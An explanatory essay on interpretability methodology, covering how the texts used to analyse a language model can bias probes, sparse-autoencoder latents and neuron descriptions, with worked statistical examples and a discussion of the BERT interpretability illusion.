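# Interpretation distribution and training distribution: how the data used to analyse a model can bias probes and feature estimates

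## Where data enter the analysis of a trained model

Interpretability researchers study which properties of an input a trained neural network represents and how it uses them to produce an output. Much of this work concerns language models, the networks behind chatbots. A model's internal workings develop during training rather than being written by engineers, so researchers have to find them afterwards. They usually do this by running texts through the trained model, recording the numbers it computes and looking for patterns. Those patterns depend on the texts as well as the model, so a researcher who draws texts from a narrow source can mistake a property of that source for a property of the model.

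### Inside a language model

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, and each layer of the model reads from that list and adds its result to it. The standard design for language models is the transformer. As Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) describe in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, its attention layers move information between token positions, while its MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers process each position separately. The MLP layers hold about two thirds of the parameters in the models studied in that paper.

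A neuron is one unit in the middle of an MLP layer. In the simplest designs, it takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at a token, adds a constant and applies a fixed nonlinear function. The result is the neuron's activation on that token, and researchers say the neuron "fires" when the activation is large. A layer of 512 neurons produces 51,200 activations on a text of 100 tokens. "Activation" can also mean a whole vector, such as the values of all the neurons in a layer at one token. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that such vectors carry rich information but mean nothing to a human reader as raw numbers. Their tool uses one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from those words.

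Researchers hope to find features in the numbers, though the field has no settled definition of the term. Gurnee and colleagues use "feature" for a property of the input that most people would recognise, such as being written in French. Many researchers also expect a feature to have a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many neurons that grows stronger as the property becomes more pronounced.

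### Why one neuron may respond to several things

A model would be easiest to interpret if each feature had its own neuron, but some neurons respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a web server) and Korean text.

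The best-known explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another, so any further feature has to overlap with others. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the drawback as interference, meaning that a readout of one feature also picks up any overlapping feature that is active on the same input. If each feature is rare, overlapping features are seldom active together, so there is little interference.

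Polysemantic neurons can also arise without such crowding. Two features may be at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the neurons, so that both neurons respond to both features even though each feature could have had its own neuron. Bricken and colleagues describe another route. Suppose a model has a single on-off neuron and four equally common features, A to D, which never occur together and each indicate a different next token. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts perfectly a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always splits its probability equally between two tokens, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the polysemantic neuron because it gives the lower loss.

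Researchers again disagree about how common such neurons are. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the field's early examples. From a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main role and about 7% have two related roles. The companion study by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, also finds that most neurons have a single dominant role, but accepts that some are truly polysemantic. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) find that neurons are a better unit of analysis than researchers had assumed.

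Part of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds to the model's output. One of their neurons adds the token "John" in response to unrelated prompts, some about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and others about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

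Cammarata notes that the share of neurons with one function depends on the threshold for weak activations, and Tigges and colleagues note that it depends on what counts as a single concept. The share must also depend on the texts analysed, because a neuron with one common use and one rare use will appear to have only one use in any collection that lacks examples of the rare one.

### How a probe works

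A probe is a small classifier that predicts a labelled property of the input from the model's activations. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents the language of a text. The researcher collects texts, labels each one French or not French, runs them through the model and records the activations at one layer. A linear probe then computes a score from each activation vector x:

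score = w · x + b

Here w holds one weight for each number in the vector and b is a constant. Another function converts the score into a probability, and training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels as closely as possible. Training the probe does not change the language model. A text has one activation vector per token, so the probe also needs a way to produce a single score. The simplest way is to average over the tokens, which is called pooling. To get a yes or no, the researcher sets a threshold and counts every score above it as a detection.

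Gurnee and colleagues trained probes that could use only a few neurons, in some cases just one, in order to find out which neurons carry a feature. They scored the probes on texts held back from training, using two measures that pull against each other. Precision is the share of the probe's detections that are correct. Recall is the share of the real cases that the probe detects. The F1 score combines them:

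F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 100 of 1,000 test texts are French, and the probe flags 120 texts, of which 90 are French. Precision is 90/120, or 75%, recall is 90/100, or 90%, and F1 is about 0.82. If the same model and probe are tested on 1,000 texts of which only 10 are French, then at the same error rates the probe correctly flags 9 texts and wrongly flags about 33. Recall is still 90%, but precision drops to about 21% because French texts make up a smaller share of the test set.

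Precision and recall also give a hint about what the probe has found. Low precision with high recall can mean, according to Gurnee and colleagues, that the neurons respond to several things or that the model represents something broader than the label. High precision with low recall can point to something narrower, such as French nouns rather than French. Even a very good score shows only that the information is present in the activations, which Shi and colleagues place near the bottom of their scale of claims about a feature. To show that the model uses the feature, a researcher has to change the feature and measure the effect on the model's behaviour.

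### What a sparse autoencoder does

A probe can only look for a property that somebody has thought of and labelled. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no labels. It is a second, smaller network that takes in an activation vector and puts out an approximate copy of the same vector, and its use lies in the step between. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on a layer of 512 neurons, and the one they studied most closely had 4,096 internal units. Each unit is a latent. (They call the units features; "latent" leaves open whether a given unit matches anything the model represents.)

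The first half of the SAE computes an activation fᵢ for each latent, setting negative values to zero. The second half gives each latent a direction dᵢ in the space of the original neurons and adds the directions up in proportion:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f₄₀₉₆d₄₀₉₆

Training minimises the squared difference between the vector and its copy, plus a penalty on the sum of the latent activations. The penalty pushes most latents to zero on any given token, so the SAE rebuilds each vector from a few active ones. If the method works, those few are easier to name than the 512 neurons. One latent might be active only on Korean text and another only on HTTP requests.

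The SAE's training objective depends only on activations, which come from whatever text the researcher ran through the model. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation samples and report, based on subjective judgement, that more data made the latents "sharper" and easier to interpret. Low reconstruction error is not enough to show that the dictionary is right. Shi and colleagues warn that an SAE can score well on the usual tests while splitting one feature of the network across several latents.

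### Three distributions

Developers might train a model on web text, code and books. A research group might then run a few hundred thousand Wikipedia sentences through it to find out what its neurons do, while the public uses it to fix spreadsheets, summarise long contracts and talk about their day.

The training distribution is the population of inputs the developers trained the model on, in this case the web text, code and books. The interpretation distribution is the population of inputs an analyst runs through the trained model to study it, in this case Wikipedia sentences. The deployment distribution is the population of inputs that the model, or a probe attached to it, receives in use. "Population" here means the whole source, of which any actual dataset is a finite sample.

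The three can differ for ordinary reasons. Many developers do not publish their training data, and running all of it through the model again would take a lot of computation even if they did. Labels exist only for some kinds of text. Gurnee and colleagues studied models trained on the Pile, a large public mixture of text, but took their probe data from specific sources, such as European Parliament proceedings to study languages and GitHub files to study programming languages. After using a probe to find an interesting neuron, they also recorded its activations over larger collections of text.

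A narrow choice of data could have made the neuron that responded to citations, dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean look more specialised than it was. English Wikipedia has plenty of citations, a little dialogue, and hardly any HTTP requests or Korean. An analyst who ran only Wikipedia through that model could easily have labelled the neuron a citation detector, because every example they looked at would have supported the label.

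A mistake like that used to matter mainly to other researchers, but it matters more now that companies use activations to monitor deployed models. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Google has deployed such probes in public versions of Gemini. They add little computation because the model computes the activations anyway, but the researchers found them fragile when inputs differed from the probe's training data, particularly when prompts were long.

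Monitoring of this kind may become more common because, according to Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch less. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, although its interpretability team does not yet consider the tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. If the data behind a monitor leave out some kind of input, an attack may go unnoticed or the system may block a harmless request.

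### Where the analyst chooses

"The data" are seldom a single choice. A typical project picks texts at several points, sometimes from different sources and often without much discussion:

- Texts to search for high activations. Analysts commonly describe a neuron or latent from the inputs on which it fires most strongly, so this choice determines which of its uses they can come across at all.
- Labelled examples for a probe. The negative examples matter as much as the positive ones, since a probe that only has to tell politicians' names from random words may learn to detect people in general.
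- Text for training an SAE. A kind of input that is missing here gives the SAE no reason to set aside latents for it, however well the model itself handles that input.
- Length of text. Cutting every document to its first few hundred tokens, or keeping only some token positions, removes whatever the model computes only later in a document or at the discarded positions.
- Text for scoring the result. This decides which mistakes can count against a description or a probe: when Tigges and colleagues report that their descriptions predict whether a neuron will fire with 95% accuracy, the comparison is with random text, which is probably an easier test than passages that nearly fit the description.

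A group that uses Wikipedia for all of these may get results that agree closely, but that would be very little evidence of how the model handles code.

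## Sampling error and conceptual bias

A group that studies a neuron using only Wikipedia can make two kinds of error. It may sample too few sentences, so its estimates depend on which ones it happened to draw. It may also make claims about text that is very different from Wikipedia. Sampling more Wikipedia sentences reduces the first error but not the second.

Let P be the distribution that a claim is about and Q the interpretation distribution. P might be the model's training distribution, its deployment distribution or something narrower such as Python code, and researchers disagree about which is right for a claim about "the model". Suppose the analyst wants a single number, such as the share of a neuron's activations that fit its description. Write T(P) for the true value under P, T(Q) for the true value under Q, and E for the estimate from n samples of Q. Subtracting T(Q) and adding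 it back gives

E − T(P) = [E − T(Q)] + [T(Q) − T(P)]

The first bracket is the sampling error, which for an average typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. The second is the conceptual bias, which does not contain n, so increasing the number of texts does not change it.

Both names are working definitions. "Sampling error" is close to ordinary usage, but it fits the first bracket only if the estimate would converge to T(Q) given enough data. If a language model is used to judge which activations fit the description and makes a systematic mistake, the first bracket includes that mistake, and more data won't remove it. "Conceptual bias" is not an established term. Statisticians study much the same problem under the name "covariate shift", which Shimodaira introduced in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (2000). Under covariate shift,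 the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between an input and its outcome stays the same. This is a strong assumption in medicine or economics, but a trained network meets it almost automatically, because the same token with the same preceding text produces the same activations whatever dataset it came from.

*Explanation Shift* (Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues, 2023) gives a small example in which explanations change without any sampling error. A fixed model adds two inputs, x₁ and x₂. In the training data x₁ ranges evenly from 0 to 1 and x₂ from 1 to 2, and in the new data the ranges swap. The predictions keep the same distribution, but their Shapley values, which divide the gap between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, change. Measured against the training averages, x₁ contributes +1 on average in the new data and x₂ contributes −1, whereas both average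 zero in the training data.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) classifies the field's errors more finely, separating estimation error from cases where a researcher measures something other than what the claim is about, and from cases where several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Conceptual bias can take either of the last two forms. Suppose all the French text in Q comes from parliamentary speeches. "Fires on French" and "fires on formal French speech" will then fit the neuron equally well, however many speeches the analyst adds. Only other kinds of French text, such as recipes or text messages, could distinguish them. The paper recommends that researchers state which input distribution their explanation is meant to cover, which would at least let readers see the gap between that distribution and the data analysed.

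### A neuron that behaves differently in code

Suppose a neuron's description fits 95% of its activations in web text but only 20% of its activations in code. Of the activations under P, 90% come from web text and 10% from code. The analyst has only web text, so Q contains no code.

T(P) = 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 20% = 87.5%

T(Q) = 95%

The conceptual bias is 7.5 percentage points. The standard error, the typical size of the sampling error, is √(0.95 × 0.05 / n), or about 0.2 points with 10,000 activations. The usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 94.6% to 95.4%, far from the right answer. With a million activations, the standard error drops to 0.02 points and the interval narrows around the wrong number. Bootstrapping, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the collected data, would not help because those data contain no code either.

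In this example, an estimate from 10,000 activations from Q is about as accurate as one from 20 activations drawn at random from P. The estimate from P has a standard error of about 7.4 points but no bias.

With two kinds of text, the bias has a simple form:

bias = (code's share of P − code's share of Q) × (fit in web text − fit in code)

Here the bias is 0.10 × 75 = 7.5 points. It would be zero if either factor were zero, so leaving out code would do no harm if the description fitted code equally well. The bias also depends on the claim. If half of P were code, the estimate from the same web sample would be biased by 37.5 points, but it would not be biased for a claim about web text alone.

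This calculation uses shares of activations, which can differ from shares of text. If code makes up 10% of the tokens but the neuron fires twice as often on code tokens as on other tokens, code accounts for 18% of the activations and the true figure falls to about 81%.

An analyst can see sampling error by drawing repeated samples from one corpus, and can get a hint of conceptual bias by switching to another corpus. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) measures how much the scores of feature descriptions vary between samples and between corpora. The best-known cautionary example is neuron 221 of the language model BERT, in which researchers saw a different concept with each dataset.

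### Correcting the mix with weights

If Q contains some code, though too little, the analyst can make each code example count for more. This is importance weighting. Let f(x) be the measured quantity for example x, and let p(x) and q(x) be the probabilities of x under P and Q. Then

Σ p(x) f(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × f(x)

The left side is the average under P, and the right side is an average under Q that weights each example by w(x) = p(x)/q(x). *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) calls the general task covariate-shifted mean estimation.

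Suppose Q is 1% code and P is 10% code. Each code activation gets a weight of 0.10/0.01 = 10, and each web activation gets 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. The weighted estimate converges to 87.5%, the true value under P, whereas the unweighted estimate converges to 94.25%.

Owen (2018) explains in *Monte Carlo* that the method requires q(x) to be above zero wherever p(x) is. If Q is all web text, every activation gets a weight of 0.9, and the weighted average converges to 85.5%, as if the description fitted no code. Analysts often divide by the total weight instead, since they may know p/q only up to a constant, which brings the estimate back to 95%. If an analyst knows only that 10% of the activations under P come from code, the true figure could be anywhere from 85.5% to 95.5%, depending on how many of those code activations the description fits. More web text will not narrow that range. *Nearest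 Neighbor-based Importance Weighting* (2021) notes that in the extreme case, where source and target have nothing in common and no link between them is known, one generally cannot learn anything about the target from the source.

Even where Q does cover P, weighting makes the estimate noisier. The usual summary is the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (Σw)² / Σw²

Suppose 100 of 10,000 activations come from code. The weights sum to 10,000 and their squares to about 18,180, so the effective sample size is 5,500, or 55% of the original.

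That figure is a rough guide at best. *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) traces the formula to a 1992 report by Kong and lists the approximations behind it. One of its objections is that the formula ignores the quantity being measured, so the same weighted sample can be good for one purpose and very bad for another. In the neuron example, code activations carry large weights and also behave differently from the rest, and a random sample will often contain 90 or 110 of them rather than exactly 100. Allowing for this, the standard error is about 0.8 points, the same as for about 1,700 random draws from P. The analyst can recover the equivalent of 5,500 draws by averaging the web and code activations separately and then combining the two averages in the ratio 90 to 10.

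Elvira and colleagues also point out that the formula uses only the weights and ignores the samples themselves. If Q is all web text, every weight is equal, so the effective sample size is 10,000 out of 10,000 even though the sample contains no code.

The formula can also overstate the sampling error. Owen estimates the chance that a ten-task software project will take more than 70 days, which happened in only 2 of 10,000 ordinary simulations. Making every task four times as long on average and then weighting the results worked badly, with an effective sample size of 4.9 and 43% of the total weight on one simulation. Lengthening only the four tasks that determine the finishing date gave an effective sample size of only 7,470 out of 200,000, but the variance was about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary simulation. A Q that differs from P can therefore give better estimates than P itself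 if it over-represents the cases that matter and the analyst knows by how much.

For language, analysts rarely know the ratio p(x)/q(x) and have to estimate it, and for whole texts it can be enormous. Owen cites a result of Chatterjee and Diaconis that importance weighting needs roughly exp(D) samples, where D is the average of ln(p/q) over texts from P. If that average is just 0.05 per token, D is 50 for texts of 1,000 tokens, and exp(50) is about 5 × 10²¹. In practice an analyst would have to weight broad groups such as "web" and "code". Differences within a group would remain as bias, for example if the code sample contained Python but no C++.

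Analysts can also choose to correct only part of the way. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes raising each weight to a power λ, where smaller values pull the weights towards 1. In the example where Q is 1% code, the results are:

| λ | Estimate settles on | Remaining bias | Effective sample out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no weighting) | 94.25% | 6.75 points | 10,000 |
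| 0.5 | 92.6% | 5.1 points | about 9,500 |
| 1 (full weighting) | 87.5% | 0 | 5,500 |

With 10,000 activations, full weighting is clearly worth the extra noise. With 100 activations, one of them from code, that one example would carry a tenth of the total weight, and the estimate would move by 10 points depending on whether it fit the description. *Stratified Learning* (2021) warns more generally that weighting can reduce bias but greatly increase variance.

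### How much text it takes to find a rare case

A missing case may be absent from Q or just rare in it. If a pattern occurs at a rate of r per token, the chance of finding none in n independent tokens is

(1 − r)ⁿ ≈ e^(−rn)

For a pattern that occurs once in 100 million tokens, a sample of 300 million should contain three cases on average. The chance that it contains none is e⁻³, or about 5%.

Doctors use the same calculation in reverse. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues advise surgeons that if a complication has not occurred in n patients, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its rate is 3/n. Likewise, an analyst who sees no instance of a pattern in 300 million tokens can rule out rates above about one in 100 million, but not lower rates.

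Measuring the rate takes far more text than finding one example. Owen shows that an estimate with a standard error of 10% of the true rate r needs about 100/r samples, or 10 billion tokens for this pattern.

These figures are optimistic for real text, where tokens are not independent. Suppose the pattern, such as an unusual surname in a biography, appears ten times in every document that contains it. If the overall rate is still one in 100 million, 300 million tokens contain only 0.3 such documents on average, and the chance of missing the pattern rises from 5% to 74%. For rare patterns, the number of separate documents may matter more than the number of tokens.

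Gurnee and colleagues ran into this problem with a neuron that appeared to respond only to French. They could not rule out that it also responded to something very rare, which random samples and summary statistics would probably miss. They suggested looking at the neuron's highest activations in kinds of text where little French should appear. This resembles Owen's advice to sample more from the region that matters, but here the analyst has to guess where that region is.

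Researchers can also construct inputs instead of relying on a fixed corpus. In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) place tokens from the model's vocabulary one at a time in a very short template and record which ones activate a given SAE latent. This reaches tokens that a corpus might hardly contain, but short templates are also an interpretation distribution with gaps, since they omit almost all context. On 100 latents, descriptions that began from this evidence scored 88.5% after revision, against 91.4% for those that began from stored corpus examples. The score combines how often the latent fires on prompts that the description covers with how often it does not fire on near misses.

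### Why the top examples change

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for neurons that detect compound words such as "prime factors" in the Pythia models, a family of language models trained on the Pile. In the probe data, many neurons separated their compound word almost perfectly from near misses. In a larger sample from the same corpus, which covered a much wider range of text, these neurons also fired on many unrelated phrases. One such neuron was neuron 111 in layer 1 of Pythia-70M, the smallest model.

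The researchers first ran 300 million tokens from the Pile's test split through the model. When they used 10 billion tokens from the Pile's training split, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples showed it firing on the letters "he" in German words beginning with "Schönhe". An analyst who saw only those 20 examples might have concluded that the neuron detects one German spelling pattern.

The two splits come from the same corpus, so this looks like sampling error, although the model had trained on the second split and not the first. If those 16 cases were the only ones in the 10 billion tokens, a sample of 300 million tokens would contain about 0.5 of them on average and would have a 62% chance of containing none.

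The "top 20" is also more selective in the larger run, where it is the top one in 500 million of 10 billion tokens, compared with the top one in 15 million of 300 million tokens in the smaller run. Applying the smaller run's cutoff to the larger run would give about 667 examples, and the 16 German ones could be a small part of them. More text gave the researchers a better view of what activates the neuron most strongly, which need not be what usually activates it.

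Average activations are steadier than top-ranked examples because an average weights each pattern by how often it occurs. A pattern that appears once in 100 million tokens barely moves the average, even if its activation is very high, but it can rank first. Removing one text from a large sample can therefore replace the top example while hardly changing the average.

The largest value also keeps rising as the sample grows. *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (Hansen, 2020) explains that the distribution of the maximum in a large sample can take only three shapes, depending on how the underlying values tail off. If the values have an upper limit, the maximum approaches it. If high values become rare very quickly, as in a bell curve, the maximum rises slowly. If their frequency falls only as a power of their size, the maximum rises much faster and its spread increases with it.

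Even the middle case, where values tail off exponentially on both sides of zero, causes trouble. For the largest of 10,000 draws, *Theory of Financial Risk* gives a median of 6.3 standard deviations. The same calculation gives about 13.6 for 300 million draws and 16.1 for 10 billion. The maximum varies from sample to sample by about 0.9 standard deviations, however large the samples are, whereas the standard error of the average falls from about 1/17,000 of a standard deviation at 300 million draws to 1/100,000 at 10 billion.

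Searches of real text show the same slow improvement as the corpus grows. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) took activations from the language model Qwen3.6-27B and searched a corpus for other passages that produced activations in nearly the same direction. They measured the match by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions. Each doubling of the corpus improved the best match by about 0.025. In one comparison, searching 10 million tokens reached 0.60, while a language model trained to write matching text reached 0.80 on its first attempt and 0.87 with the best of 64 attempts. If the trend held, the search would need about 2.5 billion tokens to reach 0.80.

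For 30% of the SAE latents tested, a batch of eight generated texts produced a higher activation than anything in the corpus. The highest activation in a corpus is therefore a lower bound on a latent's maximum activation. Even so, another language model was worse at describing the latents when given the generated texts as examples than when given ordinary corpus passages.

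## Reading a neuron from the texts that activate it most

To find out what a neuron responds to, analysts usually start with the passages that activate it most strongly. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a corpus, cut it into passages and run them through the model.
2. Record the neuron's activation at every token and keep one value for each passage, usually the highest.
3. Sort the passages by that value and keep the top ten or twenty.
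4. Look for something the top passages share, and write it down as a description of the neuron.

People used to do the last step by hand, but now a language model often does it. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, researchers took 10,000 sequences of 32 tokens from a corpus and gave Gemini Flash the ten that most strongly activated a given SAE latent. They asked it to describe the pattern common to all ten in one or two sentences, and to say so if the pattern was unclear.

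The method can be applied to anything that gives each passage a number, including neurons, latents and arbitrary directions. This is also a weakness, because sorting the passages always produces a top ten, even if the numbers are meaningless.

The method also shows only what makes a neuron fire. Liu and colleagues compared what activates an SAE latent with what the latent promotes in the model's output. The two differed in meaning for 70.7% of the latents with reliable descriptions of both. In their illustration, a latent fires on words about cats and makes words like "cute" and "lovely" more likely.

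### One neuron, three descriptions

The best-known test of the method is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* by Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021). BERT is a language model that Google released in 2018, mainly for tasks such as classifying text, not writing it. The researchers ran BERT on 624,712 sentences from four corpora: questions posted on Quora, a question-answering dataset called QNLI, Wikipedia and a collection of books. They took each sentence's embedding, a single vector that represents the whole sentence, from BERT's final layer. In the paper, a "neuron" is one number in that vector, not a unit inside an MLP layer.

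For each neuron they studied, the researchers took the ten sentences with the highest activations in each corpus. Annotators read each set and noted any pattern, without knowing how the researchers had chosen the sentences. For neuron 221, three of the corpora each led to a confident description, but the descriptions were incompatible. An analyst who had only one of those corpora would have seen no sign of a problem.

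Other neurons gave similar results to neuron 221. Annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across the four corpora, whereas a neuron with one meaning should show only one.

The researchers then repeated this with random directions. A random direction gives each number in the embedding an arbitrary weight, and a sentence's score is the weighted sum. Annotators found patterns in 80% of the top-ten sets for 25 neurons, 82% of those for 33 random directions, and only 14% of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences.

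The top sentences for a random direction usually do have something in common, since the 14% figure means that the annotators were not simply seeing patterns everywhere. But if a random direction yields a convincing pattern as often as a neuron does, such a pattern is poor evidence that the neuron has a special role in the model.

Shi and colleagues note that the paper gives no confidence intervals. If each neuron, direction or random set counts as one observation, the 95% margin on the difference between 80% and 82% is about ±20 percentage points. The results are therefore compatible with neurons being moderately better or moderately worse than random directions. The gap between either figure and 14% is much too large to be noise.

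### Why arbitrary directions look meaningful

One of the three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues offer is that sentences from different corpora occupy largely separate regions of BERT's embedding space. In an embedding with only two numbers, for example, Quora questions might cluster around (0, 0) and Wikipedia sentences around (0, 10). The sentences with the highest first number might then be near (3, 0) in Quora and near (3, 10) in Wikipedia. Both groups would have an activation of about 3, but they would be 10 units apart, so there is little reason to expect them to share a topic. A real embedding has hundreds of numbers, and an activation fixes only one of them.

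Another explanation is that sentences with nearby embeddings tend to have similar meanings. Suppose a group of questions about exam results lies at the edge of the Quora region. Those questions will rank highest along any direction that points roughly towards them, so the analyst will conclude that many different directions all detect exam results.

Finally, people read too much into sets of texts. The annotators saw a pattern in about one in seven of the random sets, whose texts had not been chosen to share one. Language models may do this too, particularly when a prompt asks them for the common pattern.

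### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

The BERT paper distinguishes concepts by how widely they match a neuron's activation:

- A global concept matches it across all kinds of text.
- A dataset-level concept matches it throughout one corpus but not in others.
- A local concept is shared by sentences in one small region of the embedding space, such as the top ten, but need not match the activation anywhere else.

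Suppose the ten Quora questions that activate a neuron most are all about exams. If exam questions become steadily more common as the activation rises, but only on Quora, "exams" is a dataset-level concept. If most exam questions activate the neuron no more than other questions do, it is only a local concept. The top ten would look the same in both cases, so the analyst can't use them to tell which kind of concept it is.

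To look beyond the top ten, the researchers used individual tokens as a rough stand-in for concepts. For each pair of a neuron and a token, they checked whether the token's frequency rose or fell steadily as the neuron's activation increased. Depending on the corpus, 22.7% to 29.6% of pairs showed such a trend, but only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora. Fewer than one in ten of the relationships found in any one corpus therefore held in all of them.

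That is still more than the 0.3% to 0.8% of pairs that would pass in all four corpora if passing in one had no bearing on passing in another. Some neurons may therefore track the same words in every corpus, although part of the excess could come from common words, whose frequencies are less noisy in all four.

The test is also strict, so the 1.9% figure may understate how often a neuron follows one concept across corpora. For a rare token, noise in one corpus could break a steady trend. A concept that Quora users and novelists express in different words would also fail the test.

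### How far the BERT result carries

The BERT study examined 25 neurons in one model, and each was a number in a sentence embedding rather than a unit in an MLP layer. The nonlinear function in an MLP layer acts on each unit separately, which encourages features to line up with individual units. Researchers call such a set of units a privileged basis. The numbers in a sentence embedding have little to set them apart in this way, because the model could work just as well if someone rotated the whole space and adjusted the weights that read from it. These numbers may well be no more meaningful than random directions, which might not be true of MLP neurons.

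A sentence embedding also doesn't show the analyst which words caused an activation. An analyst can see that an MLP neuron fired on "Paris" and not on the rest of the sentence. When a neuron has only one value for the whole sentence, it could be responding to anything that the ten sentences that activate it most have in common, including their length, tone or grammar.

Some evidence suggests that SAE latents are better units to interpret than the individual numbers in an embedding. Bouchacourt and Brison (2026), in *Explanations that Transfer*, trained SAEs on embeddings of medical questions and passages. They asked a language model to predict whether a latent, or one of the embedding's own numbers, would be active on a given text, based on a description of that latent or number. The predictions were more accurate for the latents on all six datasets.

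However, Shi and colleagues describe experiments in which control SAEs, whose directions were close to their random starting points, scored nearly as well as fully trained SAEs on several common evaluations.

### Mixed corpora and neurons tied to one token

Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, argue that their approach may avoid the illusion for two reasons. They study "next-token neurons", each of which has output weights that closely match the model's vector for one token, so it makes that token more likely when it fires. They also search for high activations in a mixed corpus, the Pile.

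The first reason is the stronger one. The researchers identify these neurons by comparing weights, without running any text, so the link to a token cannot be an artefact of the corpus. But this link describes only the neuron's output, so they still needed texts to learn when the neuron fires. In GPT-2 Small, for instance, they found an attention head that helps activate a "then" neuron in shell scripts, where "then" follows "if". An analyst with only novels could still find the neuron's link to "then" but would miss its use in scripts.

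Neo and colleagues counted how many of the Pile's component datasets appeared in each of 50 sets of top prompts. Every set drew on at least two, and 36 drew on four or more. A pattern in the prompts is therefore less likely to be specific to one source, but the count does not measure how evenly the prompts were spread. A set with 19 prompts from one dataset and one from another would count as drawing on two. The researchers accept that the illusion could still occur if a neuron activated most strongly only in one kind of text.

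Researchers still pool sources. *NeuronScope* (2026) combines strongly activating passages from a million chatbot conversations and a large web corpus to describe neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. Pooling widens the search, but the source with the highest activations can fill the whole list. If a neuron reaches 10 on at least twenty web pages and never exceeds 6 in conversations, the pooled top twenty will contain no conversations. A separate top list for each source would avoid this and let the analyst see whether the lists suggest different descriptions, as they did for neuron 221.

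Even within one corpus, the top passages can be too alike. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) found that near-identical top examples led its language model to describe surface wording, so it added five randomly chosen activating passages.

### Tests on sparse autoencoders

Researchers do not seem to have repeated the full BERT design on a recent model, with blinded annotators and random directions, but several studies from 2025 and 2026 test parts of it. The closest is *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, which covers SAE latents from two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. The researchers had each latent described from its top sequences in four corpora: the Pile, the web corpus C4, Wikipedia and GitHub code. They then measured how similar the descriptions were, using the cosine similarity of text embeddings, and compared this with the effect of other changes:

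| What changed between descriptions | Similarity, Pythia-160M | Similarity, Apertus-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Wording only | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Which ten of the top 100 sequences were used | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| The language model writing the description | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| The corpus | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Changing the corpus altered the descriptions more than drawing new examples from the same corpus did, so sampling error probably does not explain the whole difference. But switching to another language model had almost as large an effect. A similarity of 0.84 could also mean either the same concept in other words or a different concept, because short descriptions of unrelated latents may also score well above zero.

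The corpus also determined which latents the researchers could describe at all. Of 300 Pythia latents, 258 fired on at least one sequence from the Pile, but only 190 fired in all four corpora. Some latents must have failed to fire in a corpus by chance, since each sample contained only 320,000 tokens. A latent that fires once per 320,000 tokens on average would not fire in about 37% of such samples.

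These silent latents point to an advantage of SAEs over BERT's embeddings, in which every number has some value for every sentence. If a corpus lacks text that activates a latent, the analyst gets no examples, which is less misleading than getting ten irrelevant ones.

Some latents do fire on a large share of tokens, and their descriptions can again depend on which examples are chosen. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports an experiment in which a language model described one such latent several times, each time from five randomly chosen examples. When all five came from the same context, the descriptions were often specific, such as one about online marketplaces for fan-related items and resale goods. When the examples came from different contexts, the descriptions became vague, such as "negative or undesirable actions". The paper suggests that the latent may stand for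 whatever the current text is about. If so, each specific description would be right for its own context but wrong as a general account.

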